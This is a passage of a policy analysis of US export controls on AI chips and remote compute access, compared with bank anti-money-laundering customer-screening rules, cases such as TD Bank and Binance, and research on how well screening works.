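BIS softened its May 2026 guidance with an exception for companies that already had the chips. Until further notice, genuine data-center operators that otherwise follow the EAR do not have to stop using, storing or servicing chips because of the guidance, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). General Prohibition Ten forbids those activities when an operator knows its chips arrived illegally. Without the exception, some operators might have had to switch off their machines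 after reading the guidance.

### The May 2025 policy statement

BIS (2025) tried to narrow the rental gap with a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. It identified three activities that may need a license:

- **Exporting chips to a cloud company** that the exporter knows will use them to train models for companies based in China or another D:5 country.
- **Transferring chips within a country** for the same purpose, which includes a change in who uses them or what for.
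- **Providing support or services as a US person** that the person knows will be used for, or may assist, such training.

In each case the supplier must also know that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A provider that trains a model for a Chinese online retailer therefore needs no license under the statement, even if the model is among the most capable in the world. The statement also covers only training, although running a finished model could help a military-intelligence agency just as much. Section 744.6 would still apply to a US person that knowingly ran one for the agency.

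The condition is hard to apply to general-purpose models. Almost any good language model could help an intelligence analyst, so a provider may know that a Chinese developer's model could do so without knowing that an intelligence agency will use it. To know that, the provider would usually need evidence about the developer, such as a contract with the agency or a laboratory the two share.

On the same day, BIS issued companion guidance listing red flags for chip sales. These include a buyer that received no advanced chips before the October 2022 controls and a data center that cannot show it has the power and cooling to run the chips it ordered. Both are useful to a chip seller, which can check for them before delivery, but less useful to a compute provider, whose customers don't need their own data centers.

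The statement did not change the regulations, but BIS warned that it could add foreign companies to the Entity List for training models that could support these military or weapons uses, even if the companies broke no rule. Exporters generally need a license to supply a listed company, and BIS often refuses to grant one. BIS can therefore penalize a foreign cloud company without proving what the company knew.

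### Screening conditions on chip sales to China

In January 2026, BIS agreed to consider license applications case by case for sales of some advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to China. Under the rule (Federal Register, 2026), the sales must not divert manufacturing capacity from American customers, and shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the volume sold for use in the United States. An independent laboratory must also test every shipment before it leaves the country.

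Another condition requires the buyer to use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. A Chinese cloud company that buys H200s, for instance, must screen out renters to whom the EAR would forbid selling the chips. The United States has thus imposed a screening duty on a foreign company through an American seller's license.

Neither BIS nor the seller can easily check how a company in China screens its customers, which weakens this arrangement. But section 764.2(g) treats what a company tells BIS as a continuing statement, so the company must notify BIS immediately if it receives information that would lead "a reasonably prudent person" to know that an important fact has changed. If Nvidia had told BIS that a buyer screened its customers, and a news investigation then found that the buyer did not, Nvidia would probably have to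 report this. The test is close to negligence, so it is stricter on suppliers than the EAR's usual definition of knowledge.

There may be little evidence on how well the conditions work. In *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, Faisal (2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

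BIS went much further on November 19, 2026, when an interim rule on remote access took effect. It came amid a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented computing power to Chinese customers and that US authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The rule requires a license for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies that are based, or have a parent, in a D:5 country or Macau, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

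The rule still regulates the chip and does not treat the rental itself as an export. But the customer's model no longer needs a link to weapons or military intelligence, which was the main limit in the May 2025 statement. The rule also creates a violation to which the rules on helpers can apply. For example, if a data center in Malaysia obtains chips without the required license and rents a large cluster to a Chinese developer, a lender that knows this and keeps financing the chips could violate section 764.2(e).

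ABC News reports that overseas data centers serving companies in these countries must also identify their end users. This resembles a know-your-customer duty, but it applies based on the customer's location, not the amount of computing used. Its success will depend on whether data centers can discover who really owns a customer. A Chinese developer could rent computing power through a new company in a third country and name a local owner in the company's papers.

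BIS requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which it considers at higher risk of diversion. The destination alone triggers the requirement, so a seller cannot avoid it by saying it did not know who would use the chips. The drawback is that lawful buyers in those countries need licenses too. Morrison Foerster notes an exclusion for qualifying buyers and users headquartered in the United States, provided that the exporter reports the transactions.

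In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the rule as aimed at data centers "in third countries". A data center in the United States that rents chips to a Chinese company may therefore fall outside the new license requirement, although section 744.6 would still bar it from knowingly serving military intelligence.

BIS also stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. BIS will still have to apply terms such as "significant", and suppliers will probably look to BIS to explain them.

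### What would Congress change?

Several bills would limit remote access or chip sales by statute. A later administration could withdraw the November rule, but only Congress could repeal a statute.

| Bill | Main effect on suppliers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Lets the Commerce Department control remote access to chips | Passed the House 369–22 in January 2026 and awaits the Senate |
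| Cloud Security Act | Permits cloud companies to make voluntary reports | Proposed in June 2026 and not among the bills chosen for the defense package |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bars sales of the most advanced chips to China for 18 months and gives Congress a role in licensing others | Chosen for the defense package |
| Chip Security Act | Requires companies to track advanced chips shipped abroad | Chosen for the defense package |

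The Remote Access Security Act would remove the distinction between sending a chip abroad and letting a foreign customer use it over the internet. If the Commerce Department then required a license for remote access, a cloud company that served a Chinese developer without one would be the primary violator, even if the chips were in Virginia. Anyone who knowingly helped could be liable too.

FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says it would require American cloud companies to adopt know-your-customer controls. But the bill mainly gives the department authority, so the department's rules would have to set the details of any screening, including how much computing triggers a check and what a provider must do if it cannot identify the owner. The department proposed identity checks for foreign cloud customers in 2024 under a different legal power.

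The Cloud Security Act is milder because it lets providers report suspicious customers to the government but does not require them to. The EAR already invite anyone who learns of a possible export violation to notify BIS. Permission to report would therefore add most if it also protected the provider from the customer's claims for breach of contract or privacy, much as securities law protects auditors who report a client. Even then, a provider that earns millions of dollars a month from a customer may prefer not to report it.

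The two approaches could work together. A provider that faces liability for unlicensed access has a reason to investigate a customer, and legal protection would make it safer to share what it finds. Without liability, voluntary reporting would depend mostly on providers' goodwill and fear of bad publicity.

### The defense bill and the Chip Security Act

Lawmakers are trying to pass some of these measures through the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for adding the chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes this as the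 last approval needed and reports that congressional leaders could release the final text within days. Both chambers would still have to pass it.

The package is to include the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. The Remote Access Security Act is not among them, but the AI OVERWATCH Act may serve part of its purpose. Faisal reports that the AI OVERWATCH Act also targets Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centers. According to the office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), who leads the bill, the Commerce Department would have to certify that exports of less advanced AI chips would not help unauthorized parties gain remote access before approving them.

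The Chip Security Act would do the most to change what chip sellers know. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports that it would require companies to track advanced processors to prevent smuggling. Faisal adds that the Commerce Department could require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. As introduced in 2025, the bill also required exporters to tell BIS promptly if they received credible information that a chip had moved to an unauthorized place or user.

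At present, a chip seller can often truthfully say that it did not know where a distributor sent its chips. If the seller's software showed that a cluster was in Shenzhen when the license named Singapore, the seller would have strong evidence of a violation. General Prohibition Ten could then bar it from repairing those chips. According to Faisal, Nvidia has announced that it will require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its processors for government audits.

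But location data would not show who is renting the chips. A cluster that stays in an approved building in Malaysia would pass every location check even if it were serving a developer in Beijing. Location data would therefore tell the chip seller much more about smuggling than about remote access, and only the data center or cloud company could find out who its customers were.

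## What do anti-money-laundering rules require banks to know about their customers?

A bank must ask a customer questions before opening an account and monitor the customer afterward, whereas an American exporter can usually accept what a buyer tells it unless something looks wrong. The bank's duties come from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and its amendments. The Treasury Department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) writes most of the detailed rules.

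FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026) recounts that in 1992 Congress let the Treasury set minimum standards for compliance programs, and in 2001 it made the programs mandatory. Casinos, insurers and dealers in precious metals must now have them too. A bank's program must include internal controls, independent testing, a person in charge of the program, staff training and procedures for checking customers.

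Suppose a new company, Harbor Ovens, applies for a bank account. It says it imports ovens from Italy, sells them to restaurants and expects to pay its suppliers about $200,000 a month. The table gives the legal source of each step the bank takes. Section numbers refer to title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations unless marked U.S.C., for the United States Code.

| Step | Legal source |
|---|---|
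| Set up a compliance program | 31 U.S.C. § 5318(h) and § 1020.210 |
| Identify the company | § 1020.220 |
| Identify its owners | § 1010.230 |
| Build a risk profile and monitor the account | § 1020.210 |
| Make enhanced checks | §§ 1010.610 and 1010.620 for certain foreign customers, otherwise the bank's own procedures |
| Report suspicious activity | 31 U.S.C. § 5318(g) and § 1020.320 |
| Keep or close the account | Mostly the bank's own judgment, though § 1020.220 requires procedures for customers it cannot identify |

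### Who is the customer?

The bank must obtain Harbor's name, address and taxpayer number before it opens the account. It then has a reasonable time to verify Harbor's identity, for example from certified articles of incorporation, and to check government lists of terrorists. eCFR's *Subpart B—Programs* requires the bank to be able to form "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer". The bank's procedures should describe when it will refuse or close an account because it cannot form that belief.

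Articles of incorporation prove that Harbor exists but may not reveal who is behind it. FinCEN warned in *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016) that criminals and corrupt officials could hide behind companies to use the financial system anonymously. It required banks to identify a company's beneficial owners, the individuals who own or control it. The requirement is now in eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*.

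FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) explains that the bank must identify everyone who owns at least 25% of Harbor, directly or through other companies, and one person who runs it. If a woman owns 40% of a holding company that owns half of Harbor, her indirect stake is 20%, below the threshold. If she also owns 10% of Harbor directly, her total of 30% makes her a beneficial owner. If five partners each owned 20%, none would reach the threshold, and the bank would have to identify only the person in charge.

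The bank must verify the identity of each person Harbor names, and a photocopied driver's license can be enough. But the bank doesn't have to investigate whether those people own the company. It may accept what Harbor's representative says unless it knows facts that would reasonably call the information into question. Harbor is supposed to name its real owners, but a hired front man with a genuine license could pass the check.

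### What does the bank expect the customer to do?

The bank next builds a risk profile from the nature and purpose of the relationship. It would expect Harbor to receive income from restaurants and pay Italian manufacturers, and it would monitor the account against these expectations.

FinCEN does not prescribe a method for rating risk, and the customer due diligence rule does not require a bank to search the news for every customer. Banks must run enhanced checks on a few groups, such as certain foreign banks and foreigners with large private-banking accounts. For a company like Harbor, the bank decides how much more to ask. If an offshore company owned Harbor, the bank might request supplier contracts, identify people who own less than 25%, or review the account more often.

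This flexibility lets banks spend less time on ordinary customers, but it makes the quality of screening depend on each bank's judgment. Two banks could ask Harbor quite different questions and both comply.

### When must the bank report the customer?

Seven months later, Harbor receives $3 million from companies with no obvious connection to restaurants and wires it to Hong Kong the same day. When a bank analyst asks for invoices, Harbor sends three that describe the same oven.

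The bank must file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN if a transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect", for example, that the money comes from crime, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose and the bank can find no reasonable explanation for it. According to eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, the bank has 30 days to file after it first detects the relevant facts, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. In urgent cases, it must also telephone law enforcement immediately.

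"Reason to suspect" is a much lower standard than actual knowledge. The bank does not have to know what crime Harbor's money came from, or even whether there was one. It can break the rule without suspecting anything if the facts gave it reason to be suspicious.

Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports* explains that if suspicious activity continues, a bank can file a follow-up report 30 days after the end of each 90-day period, and that banks do not have to document a decision not to file. Skipping the record saves work, but it makes it harder for a bank to show later that it considered the warning signs and had a good reason to dismiss them.

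### What can the bank tell the customer?

The bank may not tell Harbor about the report or disclose anything that would reveal its existence. If someone subpoenas the report for a private lawsuit, the bank must refuse to produce it and must notify FinCEN. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with four banking regulators, explains that disclosure could alert suspects, discourage banks from reporting and endanger the people who file reports.

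The ban does not cover the underlying facts. The bank may ask Harbor where the $3 million came from, and may say it is closing the account because of suspected fraud. A customer might guess from this that the bank has filed a report, but the regulators accept that risk, provided the bank does not reveal the report itself.

A bank that reports a customer is also protected from liability to anyone for doing so, even if the report was voluntary. Harbor could not recover damages from the bank for breaching confidence by sending its records to FinCEN. Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether the bank must have acted in good faith. In *Lopez v. First Union* (1997), the appeals court in Atlanta required a good-faith suspicion that the law had been broken, but the one in New York found no such requirement in *Lee v. Bankers Trust* (1999). Under either ruling, the protection covers only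 the report, so it does not excuse the bank if it knowingly helps Harbor launder money afterward.

### Should the bank close the account?

Filing a report does not oblige a bank to close the account. *Fincen is forcing banks to rethink some customer relationships*, an opinion article in American Banker, says that for decades banks often filed a report, took no further action and kept the customer. It argues that banks will now have to decide more carefully when monitoring should lead to action.

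Closing Harbor's account would stop the bank from handling more suspicious money, but it might also interrupt an investigation and send Harbor to a less careful bank. Law enforcement can ask a bank in writing to keep an account open. Since 2021, federal law has protected a bank that does so within the terms of the request from penalties under the Bank Secrecy Act. Without such a request, keeping Harbor as a customer becomes riskier with each report, because the bank has more evidence that something is wrong.

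### How can a bank be punished if nobody proves laundering?

A bank violates the Bank Secrecy Act if its anti-money-laundering program is inadequate or it fails to file a required report. The government does not have to prove that a customer laundered money. Even if Harbor's $3 million turned out to be legitimate, the bank could owe a penalty for having no system that would have flagged it.

The main money-laundering crimes require much more. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1956, prosecutors must usually prove that the defendant knew the money came from some form of crime. They must also prove a further element, such as intent to promote crime or knowledge that the transaction was designed to hide the money's source. Section 1957 does not require this further element, but it still requires knowledge that the money came from crime and applies only to transactions above $10,000. Willful blindness can substitute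 for knowledge under both sections. Carelessly overlooking Harbor's odd invoices would not be enough.

| Action against the bank | State of mind required | Must someone have laundered money or committed fraud? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's order to fix the program | None | No |
| Civil penalty under the Bank Secrecy Act | Negligence for small penalties, at least recklessness for large ones | No |
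| Criminal charge over the program | Willfulness | No |
| Money-laundering charge | Knowledge that the money came from crime | Usually |
| Victim's suit for aiding a fraud | Actual knowledge of the fraud in most states | Yes |

Large civil penalties are still common. In August 2026, FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for willful violations, its largest such penalty against a securities broker. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) notes that the firm had paid $14.5 million in an earlier case.

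### TD Bank

In October 2024, TD Bank became the first US bank to plead guilty to conspiring to launder money. The Justice Department found that three laundering networks had moved more than $670 million through TD Bank accounts between 2019 and 2023. One man, Da Ying Sze, laundered more than $470 million there, largely by depositing cash in other people's accounts. He gave bank employees gift cards worth more than $57,000.

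Sze's deposits were conspicuous, and some staff joked about them in messages. The bank reported his large cash deposits, as the law requires, but more than 500 of the reports did not name him as the person making the deposit. Five employees helped another network by opening accounts and issuing cash cards, which the network used to withdraw about $39 million in Colombia.

The failure went well beyond these employees. From January 2018 to April 2024, the bank's automated system did not monitor 92% of its transactions by volume, worth about $18.3 trillion. The system excluded most checks and domestic electronic transfers. Managers knew the system had weaknesses but kept compliance budgets nearly flat while the bank grew.

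TD Bank admitted conspiring to run an inadequate anti-money-laundering program, file inaccurate cash reports and launder money. Its US parent company pleaded guilty to causing the bank's program and reporting failures. They agreed to pay about $3 billion to the Justice Department, FinCEN and two banking regulators. One regulator also capped the assets of TD's American retail banks at $434 billion, so they could not offset the fine by growing.

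The laundering charge depended on what the bank knew about Sze, but the program charge did not. The laundering case was stronger because employees had helped the launderers, and a company is generally criminally responsible for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit.

### Binance

Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, chose to learn very little about its customers. For years, people could open an account with only an email address. The company publicly claimed to block Americans, but it knew it had many American customers and helped some of the biggest hide their location. Under American law it was a money transmitter, so it had to register with FinCEN and run a compliance program even though it was based abroad.

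FinCEN found that Binance had failed to report more than 100,000 suspicious transactions, some connected to terrorist groups, ransomware and child sexual abuse. Binance had never filed a suspicious activity report. Its software also matched users in the United States with users in sanctioned countries, which led to about $898 million in trades between American and Iranian users.

In November 2023, Binance pleaded guilty to running an unlicensed money-transmitting business, violating sanctions, and a conspiracy that included failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering program. It agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, pleaded guilty over the inadequate program, resigned as chief executive and spent four months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

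Binance paid more than TD Bank, although Binance did not plead guilty to money laundering. A company cannot protect itself by failing to find out who its customers are when the law requires it to ask.

### Can fraud victims use red flags against the bank?

Suppose Harbor's $3 million came from retirees whom a swindler tricked into investing. The retirees cannot sue the bank for violating the Bank Secrecy Act, because courts have consistently held that private plaintiffs have no right to do so. Courts also usually reject negligence claims based on the bank's duty to screen customers, reasoning that the bank owes that duty to the government and not to strangers its customer defrauds.

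The retirees could instead sue the bank for aiding and abetting the fraud, but most states require actual knowledge of it. In *Lerner v. Fleet Bank* (2006), a New York lawyer stole clients' money from accounts he held for them and repeatedly overdrew the accounts. The federal appeals court in New York held that the overdrafts might have warned the banks of some impropriety but did not support a strong inference that they knew of the theft. The court let negligence claims proceed, because New York law can require a bank to inquire when it sees signs that someone is stealing from an account held in trust. Harbor's account is an ordinary business account, so this rule would not help the retirees.

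Once a plaintiff proves that a bank knew of a wrong, the bank's ordinary services may be enough to count as assisting it. A California appeals court accepted this in *Casey v. U.S. Bank* (2005) but found that the plaintiff had not adequately alleged that the banks knew of the particular wrong. In the *First Alliance* case (2006), a federal appeals court upheld a finding that Lehman Brothers had aided a mortgage lender's fraud by financing it. A Lehman officer had visited the lender years earlier and written that its employees had to leave their ethics at the door.

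Suspicious activity reports are secret, which makes it harder to prove what a bank knew. The retirees could not obtain a report in which the bank had described Harbor's transfers as probable fraud, though they could seek the account records behind it. Secrecy keeps honest reports from being used directly as evidence in a private suit, but victims may never see the clearest statement of what the bank suspected.

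Courts have good reason not to treat every red flag as knowledge of fraud, since a large bank's software may flag thousands of innocent transactions. But when a bank ignores strong warnings and the swindler has already spent the victims' money, the victims bear the loss. Regulators can punish the bank, but the penalty normally goes to the government.

### The rules in late 2026

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 was supposed to give banks a better way to check what companies say about their owners, by requiring most American companies to report their owners to FinCEN. FinCEN suspended that duty for domestic companies in March 2025 and ended it permanently in August 2026. FinCEN will also delete what Americans have already reported, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Only certain foreign companies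 registered to do business in the United States must still report, as Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* explains.

Banks must still ask their customers about ownership. But they have lost a database they hoped to use (Sanneh 2026, *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*). If Harbor named a front man as its owner, the bank could not check his name against a government record.

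FinCEN has also reduced how often banks must identify a company's owners. Since February 2026, they have had to do so only when the company opens its first account, instead of at every new account. A bank must ask again if it learns facts that cast doubt on the earlier answer or if its own risk procedures require it. In November, FinCEN proposed to make this change permanent. The proposal would also confirm that banks may ask about owners' immigration status where other risks justify it, and would stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer number in place of a Social Security number. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) calls the first change welcome and the other two more politically controversial. Comments are due by January 19, 2027.

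A broader proposal from April 2026 would change when banks face punishment. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) distinguishes establishing an anti-money-laundering program, which means designing it and keeping it current, from maintaining it in practice. FinCEN generally would not take enforcement action against a bank that had established a proper program unless the bank's failure to maintain it was significant or systemic. FinCEN had not issued a final rule by early December 2026.

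Under the proposal, a bank with good procedures would probably avoid a penalty for missing one report on Harbor. The proposal would have done little for TD Bank, because its system left out most transactions by design. Cases will be harder when a bank's program looks sound on paper but its analysts are too overworked to follow it, because FinCEN would have to decide when scattered mistakes become systemic.

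The changes come amid international criticism of the United States. On December 3, the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international anti-money-laundering standards, and two other international bodies concluded that the country was falling short in combating money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation, according to *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* (Appel, 2026).

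A European Union regulation adopted in 2024 will make the rules stricter and more uniform. From July 2027 it will apply directly in every member state, replacing much of the national law that now governs customer checks. It also uses a 25% ownership threshold, but the European Commission can lower it to as little as 15% for riskier types of company. Member states keep central registers of owners, and a bank must report discrepancies it finds between the register and what its customer has told it. If the bank cannot complete its checks, it must refuse the customer or end the relationship.

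The EU has also created an Anti-Money Laundering Authority in Frankfurt, which began work in July 2025. From 2028 it will directly supervise about 40 of the riskiest financial companies that operate across borders, while national regulators continue to supervise the rest.

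## How well has customer screening worked in banking?

Governments have required banks to screen their customers for more than three decades, long enough for researchers to study the results. Whether screening has worked depends on how success is measured. Banks may follow the required procedure without helping the authorities catch anyone. The checks may also deter some criminals, who then never appear in any statistic. Even if screening helps to catch and deter criminals, it may cost more than it is worth.

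### Do firms follow the procedure?

The most direct evidence comes from Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, political scientists who posed as customers to test how easily a criminal could buy an untraceable shell company. A shell company has no real business but can hold a bank account and hide its owner. Financial Action Task Force (FATF) standards require that authorities be able to trace such a company to its real owner. They usually can't if the formation agent, the firm that sets up and sells the company, never asks the buyer for identification.

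In the first round of the study reported in *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent more than 7,000 emails to about 3,700 company formation agents around the world. They posed as 21 invented consultants who said they wanted to limit their legal liability, pay less tax and keep their affairs confidential. Each email asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the agent needed. The researchers randomly varied the consultant's nationality and the email's wording to signal more or less risk.

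About 60% of these emails, sent in 2010 and 2011, received no reply. In *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (2022), Findley, Gullo and colleagues report that 22% of the agents who did reply were willing to form a company without any identification. They calculated that a criminal would have to approach an average of about 11 agents worldwide to get such an offer, about 10 in the wealthy countries of the OECD and more than 25 in offshore financial centers. American agents seldom replied, but more than 40% of those who did asked for no identification.

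The offshore centers had been under heavy international pressure to reform, so their better results are some evidence that rules can change behavior. Findley and colleagues compared the agents' conduct with the laws of each jurisdiction in 2010 and found that places with stricter laws tended to have more compliant agents. But the laws accounted for only about 17% of the variation, and agents in the United States did much worse than its laws would predict.

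A second round in 2020 and 2021 found no improvement. The share of emails that produced an offer without identification rose from 8.7% to 10%, but the researchers caution against reading much into the change, because they had searched for agents differently and some firms had left the industry. Several countries had created public registers of company owners in the meantime, but these often accepted whatever a company declared, including an entry in the British register for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven".

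The agents also responded poorly to signs of risk. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) found that a hint of terrorism made agents less likely to offer an anonymous company, but also less likely to ask for identification. Agents complied less when offered extra payment, and mentioning international law made no significant difference.

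### Do banks look harder at risky customers?

Formation agents are often small and lightly regulated, so the researchers next tested banks. This time they used real companies, which they had incorporated in places with different reputations. Australia and New Zealand signaled low risk, while the other places signaled a risk of tax evasion (the British Virgin Islands and Seychelles), corruption (Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh) or terrorist financing (Pakistan). The researchers emailed about 5,000 banks on the companies' behalf to ask how to open an account. Some emails added that the owner insisted on secrecy, and the companies' stated turnover ranged from $500,000 to $30 million.

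*Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021), an early draft of the study, reports 3,532 replies to 15,563 emails, or 22.7%. The silence cannot all be counted as screening, since about 75% of the banks had also ignored a harmless test message. The Pakistani entities and the demand for secrecy led to more refusals. But the rules require banks to ask risky customers for more proof of ownership than safe ones, and the banks did not do this. They either turned a risky customer away or treated it much like any other.

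The size of the customer made no significant difference either, so greed is not a good explanation. The published version, *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman 2024), suggests that banks may simply follow habits and standard procedures. The researchers also described the experiment to 116 scholars of international political economy, who wrongly predicted that banks would be highly sensitive to risk.

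The experiment is better evidence of how banks first respond to an email than of their screening as a whole, because some may have made stricter checks before opening an account. Still, senior officials have reached similar conclusions. In 2019 FATF's executive secretary, David Lewis, said that the preventive measures expected of banks had "a 100% failure rate" and had too often become box-ticking.

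FATF's own ratings of countries show the same gap between rules and practice. FATF grades each country's laws and institutions against 40 recommendations, using four levels. It separately grades how well they work in practice, using 11 outcomes and another four-level scale. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025), in *No Country for Dirty Money?*, converted the grades for laws and institutions to numbers from 1 to 4 and found an average of 2.5, halfway between "partially compliant" and "largely compliant". According to the Basel Institute on Governance's *Global Fight Against Money Laundering* (2025), countries are gradually improving their formal compliance, but effectiveness remains "alarmingly low".

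Countries make most of these formal improvements while FATF is monitoring them. Fracassi and colleagues found that the average score rose by 0.34 to 0.44 points in the three years between an evaluation and its follow-up, but by only 0.07 in the roughly seven years before the next evaluation. A screening law for AI suppliers would probably also need regular inspections, because a provider that passed one review would have little reason to keep improving.

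### How much criminal money do the authorities seize?

Critics often judge the system by the share of criminal money that authorities recover. The best-known estimate comes from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, whose *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (2011) concluded that authorities seize or freeze less than 1% of the money laundered through the financial system, and probably around 0.2%.

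UNODC pooled earlier studies that had used different methods and counted different crimes, and estimated that criminal proceeds were $2.1 trillion in 2009, of which $1.6 trillion was available for laundering. That $1.6 trillion was 2.7% of the world economy, with a range from 2.1% to 4%. The total would be higher if it included tax and customs offenses, and only about $580 billion if it were limited to drug trafficking and other transnational crime.

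These choices greatly affect the result. If authorities seized 0.2% of $1.6 trillion, they took about $3.2 billion. The same sum would be 0.55% of $580 billion, although some of it may have come from other crimes.

UNODC also tried a bottom-up estimate, using cocaine because the data were better than for most other criminal markets. It started with $85 billion in retail sales and subtracted about $1 billion in production costs. It then estimated that 92% of wholesale profits and 46% of retail profits were available for laundering, for a total of $53 billion. Even with the better data, the researchers had to assume how many traffickers there were and how they divided the market.

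Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) estimates that anti-money laundering policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes his calculation that authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds. His rate is about half of UNODC's, mainly because he estimates a larger total. Pol warns that the data are poorly validated and that his findings cannot be definitive.

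Europol's *Does crime still pay?* (2016) gives higher figures for the European Union. From 2010 to 2014, authorities provisionally seized or froze 2.2% of estimated criminal proceeds (€2.4 billion a year) and permanently confiscated 1.1% (€1.2 billion a year). Europol had better records of seizures than the global studies did, but seven of the 28 member states provided no figures.

Europol's estimate of criminal proceeds, €110 billion, is low compared with UNODC's. If criminals in the EU earned 3.6% of the region's GDP, as UNODC estimated for the world, the confiscation rate would be about 0.25% instead of 1.1%. Authorities recover little by every estimate, but the estimates are too rough to compare countries or to tell whether a reform has helped.

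They are also an imperfect test of banks in particular. Police may find criminal money through informants or searches, without help from a bank. Some criminal money never reaches a bank, because drug dealers can spend cash on new stock and everyday expenses.

### What happens to suspicious activity reports?

The number of suspicious activity reports has grown in both the United States and Europe. In the EU, reports per person rose by almost 240% in the average country between 2006 and 2014.

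*Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?* (Jensen, Hansen and Rose, 2025) examined the 28 countries that belonged to the EU during the period studied. The average country had about 230 reports and one money-laundering conviction a year for every 100,000 people. At first, countries with more reports appeared to have more convictions, though each additional report seemed to add less. But reports and convictions had both been rising over time, and once the researchers accounted for this trend within countries, they found no statistically significant relationship.

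One explanation is that banks file reports to protect themselves. Jensen and colleagues describe an economic model in which heavy fines for missing a suspicious transaction lead banks to report almost anything doubtful. Investigators then struggle to find the useful reports among the rest. Compliance officers told the researchers they call these filings "defensive reports".

Brookings' *What the FinCEN leaks reveal about the ongoing war on dirty money* cites a comparison in which the number of Dutch reports fell in the late 2000s while conviction rates rose. American reports soared over the same period with no such rise in convictions. The comparison attributes the difference to a more cooperative relationship between Dutch banks and regulators, but the two countries differ in too many other ways to be sure.

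Laundering convictions are also a narrow measure of what reports achieve, because a report may help police convict someone of drug trafficking without adding a laundering charge. *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (Nazzari and Reuter, 2025), a long review of the research, found evidence that the system helps enforce the law against criminal enterprises. *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (Global Anticorruption Blog, 2025) describes American findings that reports frequently gave investigators further details about traffickers and smugglers or corroborated other evidence.

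An earlier review by Reuter and the criminologist Michael Levi found that, in countries with many reports, investigators seriously followed up only a small proportion. The two findings are compatible because most reports may lead nowhere by themselves but still help police who already have a suspect and search for the name.

### Does screening deter crime?

Screening may deter crime even if the authorities seize little money. If a trafficker decides that banks are too risky and keeps his money in cash, or gives up the business, the authorities have nothing to seize. Fracassi and colleagues make this point about the estimates of seized money. Sharman (2025), in *The Sixth Bahamas Conference on Financial Crime*, recounts that critics of Nazzari and Reuter's paper raised a similar objection at a conference in the Bahamas in January 2025. They said that nobody knows how much laundering there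 would be without the rules. FATF's vice-president, Jeremy Weil, added that the system was still developing and that the next round of evaluations would focus more on effectiveness.

If screening deterred laundering, launderers would probably charge more or find the work harder, but Nazzari and Reuter found no evidence of either. El Khoury, an IMF lawyer, says in *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps* (2026), a review of a book on the subject, that laundering has not been meaningfully curtailed and that its scale is still broadly consistent with long-standing estimates of 2% to 5% of the world economy. The match with those estimates is limited evidence, because the IMF first published the range in 1998 and it is wide enough to hide a large fall or increase.

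Fracassi and colleagues tried to measure the effect of stronger rules more directly. FATF schedules its evaluations years in advance, so their timing has little to do with recent crime. The researchers matched each country under evaluation with five similar countries that were not, and compared them over the next four years.

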